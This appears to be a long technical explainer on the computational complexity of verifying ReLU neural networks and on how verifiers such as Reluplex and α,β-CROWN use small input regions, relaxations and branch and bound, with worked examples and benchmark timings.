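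The output is the sum of all the spikes. For the inputs 1, 4 and 13, the three departments contribute 3. If all three people know each other, the sums 5, 14 and 17 contribute another 3, and the output is 6. If 4 and 13 do not know each other, there is no spike at 17 and the output is 5. Even for inputs between these numbers, an output above 5 requires all six contributions to be positive, so each input must lie within 1/8 of some person's number. The sum of any two inputs then lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two people's numbers, where the network has a spike only if those people know each other. The maximum is therefore 6 if a suitable group exists and at most 5 otherwise.

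A company of 10,000 people in five departments yields a network with at least 30,000 ReLUs but only five inputs. The number of inputs depends only on the size of the group, so a larger company adds neurons but no inputs. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time of every algorithm for finding the group has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues carry this bound over to verification, showing that for a fixed number of hidden layers, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d)·N^o(d) for any function ρ. Enumerating linear regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case.

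Additional hidden layers also make the problem harder as measured by the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. The hierarchy ranks problems that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. A W[1]-hard problem is unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, just as an NP-hard problem is unlikely to be in P. The classes are based on the problem of satisfying a Boolean circuit by setting exactly k of its inputs to true. Higher classes allow more gates with three or more inputs on a path through the circuit. Verification with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard when the parameter is the network's number of inputs, because each extra layer of ReLUs can simulate another layer of "and" or "or" gates.

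If the number of layers has no limit, verification is NP-hard even for networks that take a single number as input. The proof encodes k choices as k digits of that number, and successive hidden layers read off the digits. So networks with few inputs are easy to verify only if they also have few layers.

### Narrow networks

The construction with one input still uses wide layers, because it needs neurons for every possible value of a digit. Limiting each hidden layer to one neuron makes verification easy. Each layer then applies a monotonic function, so a network with one input and L such layers is also monotonic. It has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and a verifier can compute them all in polynomial time.

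*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that four neurons per layer are enough to make the problem NP-complete, even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes an assignment of true and false as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes ¼ + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network is continuous, and the gap between these ranges gives it room to change its output gradually. Binary digits would not work because the leading digit changes at ½ with no gap.

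The network must also reject inputs that encode no assignment. For this purpose the proof uses a function F that removes a leading digit:

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least ¼ and less than ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least ¾
- F(x) = 1 otherwise

Starting from 7/16, F gives ¾ and then 0. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.2, then 1, and 1 every time after that. After n applications, the result is 0 for exactly the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments of n variables. The set of these numbers repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, which explains the word "fractal". The network needs only two neurons per layer to apply F repeatedly.

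F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network replaces both jumps with steep ramps of width ε. The ramps produce some false zeros, but each lies very close to a code with too few digits. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits of such codes so that they also stand for assignments. The remaining layers read the digits one at a time and record which clauses are false. Each layer has four neurons: one holds the input, one holds the record of the clauses, one holds the result of the test with F, and one does the working arithmetic. The output is 0 at the code of any satisfying assignment, and at least ½ on the whole interval if no assignment satisfies the formula.

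| Neurons per hidden layer | Any input from 0 to 1 | Only inputs that encode assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | Open | NP-complete |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* conjectures that width 2 is also NP-hard. Even if width 2 turned out to be easy, this would help few users, since networks in use are much wider. The hard networks are also unusual in their depth, which is proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses, and in their ramps, which must be extremely steep. For 10 variables and 10 clauses, the proof sets ε to 4⁻³³², or about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

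### Noise, approximation and rounding

The steep ramps and exact coincidences in hard queries suggest that small changes to the numbers might make these queries easier. Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis, which can test this idea. An adversary chooses the worst instance, small random noise changes every number in it, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. This explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, although some carefully built programs make it slow.

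Soltanalian's theorem about random changes to a network is a result in smoothed analysis. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). The noisy values are then clipped to between −2 and 2 and rounded to a fine grid, while the region and the output threshold stay the same. The theorem states that no complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most specialists believe it does not contain NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and a box with sides of length 1.

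An ordinary reduction would fail under the noise, because one false clause lowers the output of the network with 11 ReLUs by 1 at a corner of the box, however many clauses the formula has, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem of Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. With four ReLUs per clause, the network's maximum output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula with m clauses and at most 0.3m for a formula of the other kind. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

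The noise changes the output by no more than about 0.009m on average, anywhere in the box. Both this bound and the margin grow in proportion to m, so the bound stays below the margin for larger formulas. The noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04 percent for the 64 or more clauses that the proof requires. A fast verifier for the noisy networks could therefore solve the original problem with high probability. The proof depends on the noise being this small, because at four times the level, the average effect allowed by the same bound would exceed the margin.

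The margin also shows that even approximating the maximum can be hard. A method that estimated the maximum of these networks, before any noise, with an error below 5 percent could distinguish m/3 from 0.3m. Froese and colleagues prove more generally that no polynomial-time method can approximate a network's maximum over a region to within any constant factor, however large, unless P = NP. The maximum of each network in their proof is either positive or at most 0, and an estimate within any constant factor would show which. Interval arithmetic doesn't contradict this result, because it gives an upper bound on the maximum without guaranteeing how close that bound is.

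The proofs so far use exact fractions of any length, whereas computers use finite-precision arithmetic, storing each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can verify a network with one such input by running it on all of them. The hardness of verifying single-input networks therefore depends on numbers that grow longer with the formula. But five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to test exhaustively.

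Finite precision does not lower the worst-case complexity in general. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved that verification in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification is a formula about bit vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, so this problem is probably harder than verification with exact fractions, partly because the specifications are richer. If the number format is fixed and linear inequalities describe the region and the forbidden output, the problem remains in NP, because a counterexample has a fixed number of bits per input and a computer can check it quickly.

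Noise drawn once at random also differs from uncertainty about the weights. Hardware faults, for instance, can alter weights, so an engineer might ask whether any weights within a small tolerance could lead to a forbidden output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs and for very small tolerances. Unknown weights in successive layers are multiplied together, so the conditions are nonlinear even when every neuron is linear.

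### A small region

A small tolerance on the weights does not remove the difficulty, and a short argument shows that a small region of inputs does not remove it either. Take any hard query about a network f on the box where each input lies between 0 and 1. Choose a side length ε and a corner a for a smaller box, and define a new network by

g(z) = f((z − a)/ε).

As z moves through the small box, (z − a)/ε moves through the whole of the original one. The network g therefore produces exactly the same outputs on the small box as f does on the large one, and a counterexample for either query gives one for the other. Building g takes almost no work. If the first hidden layer of f computes max(0, Wx + b), the first hidden layer of g computes

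max(0, (W/ε)z + b − Wa/ε),

and all later layers stay the same. The two networks have equally many inputs, layers and ReLUs, and a ReLU that is unstable for f on the large box is unstable for g on the small one. Only the weights and biases of one layer change, and writing them down takes about log(1/ε) extra digits for each number.

In the network with 11 ReLUs, for example, let ε = 0.01 and let a be the origin. The ReLU max(0, ½ − x) becomes max(0, ½ − 100z), and the clause penalty max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) becomes max(0, 1 − 100z₀ − 100z₁ − 100z₂). The counterexample (0, 1, 1, 0) moves to (0, 0.01, 0.01, 0) and still gives an output of 2. The radius of the local robustness query shrinks from ½ to 0.005, but the query is exactly as hard. Verification is therefore NP-hard for every fixed box size, however small.

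The new network's weights of 100 are much larger than those usually found in trained networks, but they can be replaced by layers with smaller weights. Suppose the small box has its corner at the origin and one neuron per input computes max(0, 2z). Because z is never negative there, the output is 2z, and the box that reaches the next layer has sides twice as long. About log₂(1/ε) such layers stretch the small box to the original size. For ε = 1/1,024, ten layers are enough, and with 784 inputs they add 7,840 neurons. All the added neurons are stable on the region, so k does not change. The networks that Soltanalian uses, before any noise, have one hidden layer and no weight above 1 in size. With the doubling layers in front, they give hard queries on tiny boxes with no weight above 2.

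Extra width can have the same effect as extra depth. If one extra hidden layer holds 100 copies of each input, and every neuron in the next layer receives all the copies with its original weight, the copies add up to 100z, so a box with sides of 0.01 again behaves like one with sides of 1. A region's effective size depends on how much the network magnifies the differences between the inputs in it, and many modest weights can magnify them as much as a few large ones.

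The argument builds a new network for each box size. A fixed network becomes easy to verify when the box is small enough, provided that no ReLU has a sum of exactly 0 at the centre of the box. Each sum changes continuously with the inputs, so in a small enough box every sum keeps its sign. Every ReLU is then stable once the bounds are tight enough, and one linear program is enough to answer the query. For any network in which no ReLU's sum is 0 over a whole area, almost every point therefore has a box around it that is small enough to be easy, but no single size is small enough for all networks.

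Shrinking a box can reduce the number of unstable neurons, and with it the number of linear regions inside the box, but it doesn't change the number of neurons, layers or varying inputs. Of the guarantees proved so far, a smaller box can therefore improve only the 2ᵏ bound, and it helps only if few neurons remain unstable. When Gopinath and colleagues argue that many activation functions behave linearly on a small cluster, they assume that trained networks meet this condition on clusters the size of theirs. No complexity theorem can establish that, because it depends on the trained weights and on where the data lie.

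## How a small region removes work from the solver

Most complete verifiers combine the same steps. They compute bounds for every neuron, replace the stable neurons with linear functions, and try to settle the query with a linear program or something cheaper. Only if that fails do they split the query into cases. A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to follow all of this by hand:

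h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₃ − h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y > 0 for every input in the region. If y is the right label's score minus a wrong label's score, this is targeted robustness. The solver checks whether any input in the region gives y ≤ 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the weighted sums inside the three ReLUs.

### Bounds and stable neurons

Interval arithmetic gives the following ranges on the unit square and on three small boxes with a half-width of 0.05.

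| Region | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Unstable | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 8 |
| Box around (0.8, 0.6) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.55 to 1.85 | none | 1 |
| Box around (0.6, 0.55) | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 1.1 to 1.4 | h₂ | 2 |
| Box around (0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.15 to 1.45 | h₂ | 2 |

In the box around (0.8, 0.6), all three neurons are active everywhere, so the verifier can replace each ReLU with its sum. The network becomes a single linear function:

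y = (2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂ + 0.5

Since x₂ is at least 0.55 in this box, one linear program proves that y ≥ 1.05.

The box around (0.6, 0.55) crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches. If x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ is active and y is again x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + 0.5, which is at least 1.05. Two linear programs therefore prove the claim. Reducing the half-width to 0.025 would make h₂ stable and leave only one case.

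Around (0.6, 0.6), h₂ is unstable however small the box is, because the centre is on the line and s₂ runs from −2r to 2r for a box of half-width r. Katz and colleagues point out that the same problem affects an earlier method by Bastani and colleagues, which considers only neighbourhoods in which every ReLU keeps one state. It is unclear how that method would handle a point where a ReLU's input is exactly zero.

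In a box of half-width r, the weighted sum at a neuron in the first hidden layer differs from its value at the centre by at most r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The neuron is stable exactly when its weighted sum at the centre is at least that far from 0. How small r must be therefore depends on the number of inputs. If r = 0.05 and every weight has size 0.05, the sum can vary by only 0.005 in each direction with two inputs, but by 1.96 with 784.

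### Relaxing the unstable neurons

A verifier does not have to treat every unstable neuron exactly. Suppose the bounds show that a sum s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The verifier can replace the equation h = max(0, s) with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The resulting linear program is called a relaxation because it also allows values of h that the neuron cannot produce. Its minimum for y may be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so a positive minimum proves the claim without any split.

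On the unit square, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −2 and the relaxation gives y ≥ −0.75. Neither bound proves the claim, which is false. The relaxation reaches its minimum at the input (0.25, 0), and running the real network there gives y = −0.25. This is a counterexample, so the verifier can answer the query without working through any of the eight cases. *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier with a similar check, which uses a linear constraint solver to find a suspicious input and then runs the network on it.

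### Splitting into cases

When both inputs range from 0.2 to 1, the neuron h₃ is active throughout the box, but h₁ and h₂ are unstable. The claim is true, because the lowest value of y is 0.1, at (0.2, 0.2). But the relaxation gives only y ≥ −0.3, and the input it produces isn't a counterexample, so the verifier has to split.

If the verifier splits on h₂ first, the relaxation gives y ≥ 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof. It doesn't need to split on h₁, because the triangle for h₁ is exact at (0.2, 0.2), where s₁ is at its lower bound. If it splits on h₁ first, it settles the half where h₁ is active, but the other half still needs a split on h₂.

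This procedure is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open subqueries and computes a lower bound on y for each. It discards a subquery if the bound is positive, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the subquery again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and which subquery they take next.

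A verifier can also split the input box. In the example, repeatedly halving the longer side takes five halvings and leaves six boxes, while splitting on h₂ takes one split and leaves two halves. The difficult corner (0.2, 0.2) lies on the line x₁ = x₂, so h₂ remains unstable in every box that contains the corner. Splitting along the line where a neuron switches always makes at least that neuron stable, but Yin and colleagues note that halving an input range may not make any neuron stable.

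Halving the box tightens the bounds in every layer and is often worthwhile when there are few inputs. PyRAT, which took third place in VNN-COMP 2026, splits the inputs on smaller problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. For networks with many inputs, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits, citing earlier evidence that they are far more efficient.

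### Reluplex

Reluplex postpones splits for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, which adjusts the variables' values until they satisfy all the constraints or the method shows that no values can. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and allowed their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily. The solver first satisfies the linear constraints and then corrects the pairs of values that violate the function.

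On the unit square, for example, suppose the current values are x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.5 and h₃ = 0. All the linear constraints hold and y = −0.5, but h₃ is wrong, because s₃ is 0.5. Reluplex can repair either side of the ReLU:

- It can raise h₃ to 0.5. Every ReLU is then correct and y = 0, so (0.5, 0) is a counterexample.
- It can lower s₃ to 0 by moving x₁ to 0.25. This makes h₂ wrong, because s₂ is now 0.25 while h₂ is still 0.5. Lowering h₂ to 0.25 repairs it and gives the counterexample (0.25, 0), where y = −0.25.

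Neither route needs a split. But repairs can repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

During the search, Reluplex also derives tighter bounds from the linear equations, so splitting on one neuron can determine whether others are active. In the example, if h₃ is inactive, then 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. On the unit square, this means x₁ ≤ 0.25 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, so s₁ is at most −0.25 and h₁ must be inactive too. This rules out two of the eight cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough for the tighter bounds to fix all the others.

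If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can undo several splits at once. For example, if it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits, but the first five were enough to cause it, it can undo the last three without trying their other halves.

The split counts show how much of the search these methods avoid. Under one property, a network must never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks with 23,940 splits in total, or 570 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 21, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Another property, about distant and slower intruders, took about 37,000 splits per network for the 41 networks on which Reluplex finished. Both per-network counts are tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states, but they differ by a factor of about 65 for networks of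 the same size.

Reluplex benefits from a small region because it treats ReLUs lazily. Katz and colleagues report that when the inputs are confined to a small neighbourhood, the solver determines that many ReLUs are fixed. Global robustness involves larger domains, where fewer ReLUs are fixed and the solver has to split more often.

### Branch and bound today

The leading verifiers now compute bounds for the whole network first and then search. α,β-CROWN, for example, computes most of these bounds without solving a linear program. For each unstable ReLU, it keeps the upper side of the triangle and a single lower line, h ≥ αs, where α is a tunable number between 0 and 1. It then substitutes these lines back through the layers to get a lower bound on y that is linear in the inputs.

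For the box with sides from 0.2 to 1, this bound is

y ≥ 0.875x₁ + 0.875x₂ − 0.65

Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes only simple arithmetic. At the centre, (0.6, 0.6), the right-hand side is 0.4. Moving to the worst corner lowers it by the half-width times the sum of the absolute coefficients, 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, which gives −0.3, the same result as the linear program. A graphics processor can do such calculations for many subqueries at once.

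Plain bound propagation handles each neuron separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that it therefore cannot pass on the condition introduced by a split. For example, if the verifier splits on h₁ and takes the half where h₁ is active, the bound becomes y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, whose minimum over the whole box is 0.3. But this half contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The verifier can therefore subtract β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0 (the β in α,β-CROWN), because this never raises the bound at an input in that half. With β = 0.5, the x₁ and x₂ terms cancel and the bound improves to 0.6.

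*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of the box, because a bound that fails on the whole box may still prove the claim on part of it. In the example, a counterexample would need 0.875x₁ + 0.875x₂ − 0.65 ≤ 0, so x₁ + x₂ could be at most 0.743, which makes h₁ inactive. Since each input is at least 0.2, neither can exceed 0.543. On this smaller box the relaxation gives y ≥ −0.07, which narrows the range for each input to between 0.2 and 0.248. The next bound is y ≥ 0.076, which proves the claim without a split.

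On the ACAS Xu benchmark, clipping of this kind reduced the number of subqueries from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. On one set of queries about control systems, it reduced the number by 96 percent. These reductions come from shrinking boxes during the search, which helps for the same reason that starting with a small region does.

A large initial region can also weaken thousands of later subqueries because its bounds are loose. Zhou and colleagues report that existing tools usually compute the hidden-layer bounds once, for the whole region, and keep them during the search, because recomputing them for every subquery takes too long. In one of their examples, with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subquery, compared with 0.3 seconds for their shortcut.

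### Tighter bounds on small boxes

A smaller box can make a query easier even if it leaves the same number of unstable neurons, because it can tighten the triangle relaxation of each one. The triangle's upper side is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Halving both bounds halves this gap.

The boxes around (0.6, 0.6) show the effect, since h₂ is unstable in all of them:

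| Half-width | Unstable neurons | Interval bound on y | Relaxation bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

At a half-width of 0.4, the verifier has to split into cases. At 0.2, the same two neurons are still unstable, but the relaxation proves the claim without splitting. At 0.1 and below, even interval arithmetic is enough. The count of 2ᵏ cases doesn't reflect this improvement because it includes both states of every unstable neuron, whether or not the verifier has to try them.

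Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that for every network with finitely many layers, there is a constant L such that interval arithmetic gives an output range at most L times as wide as the input box. Halving the input box enough times therefore makes the error as small as the user likes. In one of their examples, the property requires an output of at most 20, and interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 22. After the verifier halves the range of one input, the two output ranges together cover 2 to 20, which proves the property.

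Carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers also reduces the error, without shrinking the box. In the same example, the two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is their difference, x + 2y, so its true range is 6 to 16. This method gives the exact range only when the neurons are stable, so it also works better on a small box.

Tighter bounds matter even more in deep networks because, as Yin and colleagues point out, a small loss of precision grows from layer to layer. If the bounds on the first layer are too wide, the ranges in the second layer are wider still, and some neurons there will look unstable although they never switch. A smaller box reduces the error in the first layer. But the constant L can be enormous, as in the rescaled networks that have hard queries on tiny boxes, so the theorem doesn't determine how small a box must be for a particular network.

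### The price of covering a whole domain

If small boxes are easy, one might try to verify a whole domain by dividing it into small boxes. The trouble is the number of boxes. Halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2ᵈ smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues note that removing Δ unstable ReLUs divides the worst-case number of cases by 2^Δ. If each smaller box has Δ fewer unstable neurons than the original k, the total changes from 2ᵏ to

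2ᵈ · 2^(k − Δ) = 2^(k + d − Δ)

The division leaves the worst-case total unchanged if each box loses exactly d unstable neurons (Δ = d), reduces it if each loses more, and increases it if each loses fewer.

The worked network fails this test on the unit square. Halving both sides gives four squares. The one next to (0, 0) has two unstable neurons and each of the others has one, so the total is 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 cases, compared with 8 before. Boxes of side 0.1 give 100 queries, of which 76 have no unstable neurons, 23 have one, and one has two. The total is then 126 cases, even though almost every query is trivial.

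The number of inputs makes an enormous difference:

| | 5 inputs, as in ACAS Xu | 784 inputs, as in MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes after halving every side once | 32 | about 10²³⁶ |
| Unstable neurons each box must lose to break even | 5 | 784 |
| Boxes of side 0.1 in a domain with sides of length 1 | 10⁵ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. To break even, each box must have five fewer unstable neurons than the original region, which is plausible when that region has up to 300. Cutting each range into ten gives 100,000 queries, which is manageable if each is quick. With 784 inputs, halving every range cannot break even if the network has fewer than 784 unstable neurons. Parallel computing doesn't help, since cutting each range into ten would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes, too many for any realistic number of machines.

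The rule compares worst-case totals, and a good verifier can do better by dividing the domain unevenly. It halves one side at a time and stops dividing a box once that box is proved. Wang and colleagues split the input with the most influence on the output, and they avoid splitting inputs that can only raise the output or only lower it. In the example with sides from 0.2 to 1, halving produces small boxes only near the difficult corner. Uneven division helps most when few inputs matter. If a proof requires a small range for every one of 784 pixels, changing the order of the halvings does not make it feasible.

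Splitting on a neuron avoids the dependence on d. It creates two subqueries, each with at least one fewer unstable neuron, so it never increases the worst-case count.

### Why clusters avoid this price

DeepSafe's clusters do not cover the domain, so their number depends on the data and not on d. Each cluster contains at least one labelled point, so the 60,000 MNIST training images can produce at most 60,000 clusters, or 540,000 queries if the user checks all nine wrong labels for each. That is still a lot of work, but far less than checking 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The saving comes entirely from leaving the space between the clusters unverified.

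Gopinath and colleagues' proposal thus gets the benefit of small regions without having to cover the whole input space. The size of the benefit depends on where the clusters lie. Their clustering program uses only the data, not the network's weights, so it works with any architecture but cannot keep clusters away from the places where neurons switch. A cluster centred on a switching line such as x₁ = x₂ has an unstable neuron however small its radius. Katz and colleagues had suggested choosing regions where the ReLUs are fixed. That would make each query easier, but the data may give no reason to expect a single label in those regions.

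## Measured solver time against region size and network size

A small region reduces verification time only if it is small enough for the given network, and theory does not settle how small that is. Timings of real solvers give part of the answer. They also provide a check on the common belief that verification time grows exponentially with network size.

### One network, five points and five radii

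In 2017 Katz and colleagues timed Reluplex on regions of different sizes around the same inputs. They took one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary points, and checked local robustness at each point with radii of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. Three of the points gave these answers, with times in seconds:

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 | proof, 863 | proof, 14,560 |
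| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 | proof, 436 | proof, 4,344 |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 | proof, 99 | proof, 1,331 |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 | proof, 53 | proof, 221 |
| 0.01 | proof, 57 | proof, 1 | proof, 6 |

Proofs became faster each time the radius shrank. At point 5, the time fell from about four hours to 6 seconds as the radius shrank to a tenth of its initial value. At point 2, where all five queries ended in proofs, the time fell from 5,880 seconds at radius 0.1 to 57 seconds at 0.025.

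The time needed to find a counterexample followed no such pattern. At point 1, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find one at radius 0.05 but 239 seconds at 0.075, although the larger region contains every counterexample in the smaller one. The slowest query at point 1 was the proof at 0.025. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, but for a proof it has to rule out the whole region. Shrinking a region can therefore make a query slower if it removes every counterexample. At point 4, the result also changed from a counterexample at 0.05 to a proof at 0.025.

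Proof times fell more slowly than the volume of the regions. The regions have five dimensions, so halving the radius divides the volume by 32, but going from 0.1 to 0.05 made the proof only about 9 times faster at point 3, 11 times faster at point 5 and 21 times faster at point 2. The box of radius 0.1 around point 5 can be divided into 32 boxes of radius 0.05. If each took 1,331 seconds, the time Katz and colleagues measured for a box of that size centred on point 5, the total would be 42,592 seconds, almost three times as long as the single large query. The true total could be lower or higher, because the box they timed is not one of these 32, which have point 5 at a corner. Still, the figures suggest that on this network small regions save time overall only if the user leaves most of the large region unchecked.

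In a second experiment, Katz and colleagues kept the radius at 0.018 but changed the property to require that every advisory's score stay within ε of its value at the centre of the region. They proved this for ε = 0.03 at all five points they tried, in 400, 512, 747, 934 and 38,161 seconds. The network and radius were the same throughout, so the 95-fold difference between the fastest and slowest proofs must come from where the regions lie.

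The slow point was also where the property came closest to failing. It was the only point where the property failed at ε = 0.02, and Reluplex took 7,548 seconds to find the counterexample. At ε = 0.01, it found one in 5 seconds. Counterexamples are easy to find when a property fails by a wide margin, and loose bounds are enough to prove a property that holds by a wide margin. The slowest queries at this point were between these extremes.

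### Local and global robustness in 2017

Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could handle networks of several hundred neurons for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness. This is weaker evidence about the effect of region size, because a global query covers a larger domain but also contains two copies of the network, so a network with 300 ReLUs produces a query with 600.

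Both differences make a global query harder, so comparing the two limits doesn't isolate the effect of region size. The radius experiment changes only the size of the region.

### Unstable neurons and training

A region's size affects the solver mainly through which neurons it leaves unstable and how loose their bounds are. Many neurons can be unstable. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the hidden layers have 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and 800 to 1,600 of these are unstable, or 13 to 26 percent.

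One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 changes the number of unstable neurons without changing the region or the outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program, ReluSplitter, that makes stable neurons unstable while the network continues to compute the same function. A simple case shows that this is possible. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum s lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and outputs s. Two neurons that switch at s = 2 can take its place, because

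s = 2 + max(0, s − 2) − max(0, 2 − s).

The verifier now has two unstable neurons where it had none, although nothing about the network's behaviour has changed.

The benchmark has 120 queries, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones, which get three times the original time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94, and SuperSimple, which never splits, 52. The strongest verifiers can therefore handle many added unstable neurons, but these totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't measure how much those neurons slow verification.

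Training can also make a network easier to verify. Certified training minimises a loss that includes bounds over a whole region around each image, so it favours weights that make those bounds tight. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers this way. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

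| Images and radius | Width | Correct labels | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

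On CIFAR-10, the queries with the larger radius timed out far less often. This is consistent with the Reluplex experiment, which kept the network the same, because here each network was trained for its own radius. Training for a radius of 8/255 probably forces more neurons to be stable across the region, but it also lowers accuracy from about 84 to 57 percent. A user who can choose the training method can therefore make queries easier without shrinking the regions, but may end up with a worse classifier.

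The effect of width also varies. The wider network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one at radius 2/255 and 70 percent more on TinyImageNet, but no more at 8/255. The timeouts at 2/255 leave it unclear which network is more robust. The standard network had a larger share of queries proved safe, but if every unanswered query were safe, the wider network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent.

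### The ACAS Xu queries in 2017 and 2026

VNN-COMP still uses the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex, so solvers nine years apart can be compared on the same networks and regions. The competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Because the 186 queries have to fit into six hours, each has a limit of 116 seconds. The Reluplex times below come from Katz and colleagues. The PyRAT times come from Ladner and colleagues and exclude PyRAT's start-up time of 7.5 seconds.

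| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, on 45 networks | 41 proofs, 9,622 s on average; 4 timeouts | 45 proofs, at most 2.8 s each |
| 5 | proof, 19,355 s | proof, 3.2 s |
| 6 | proof, 180,288 s | proof, 10.3 s |
| 7 | timeout | counterexample, 1.8 s |
| 8 | counterexample, 40,102 s | counterexample, 1.4 s |
| 9 | proof, 99,634 s | proof, 2.1 s |
| 10 | proof, 19,944 s | proof, 1.6 s |

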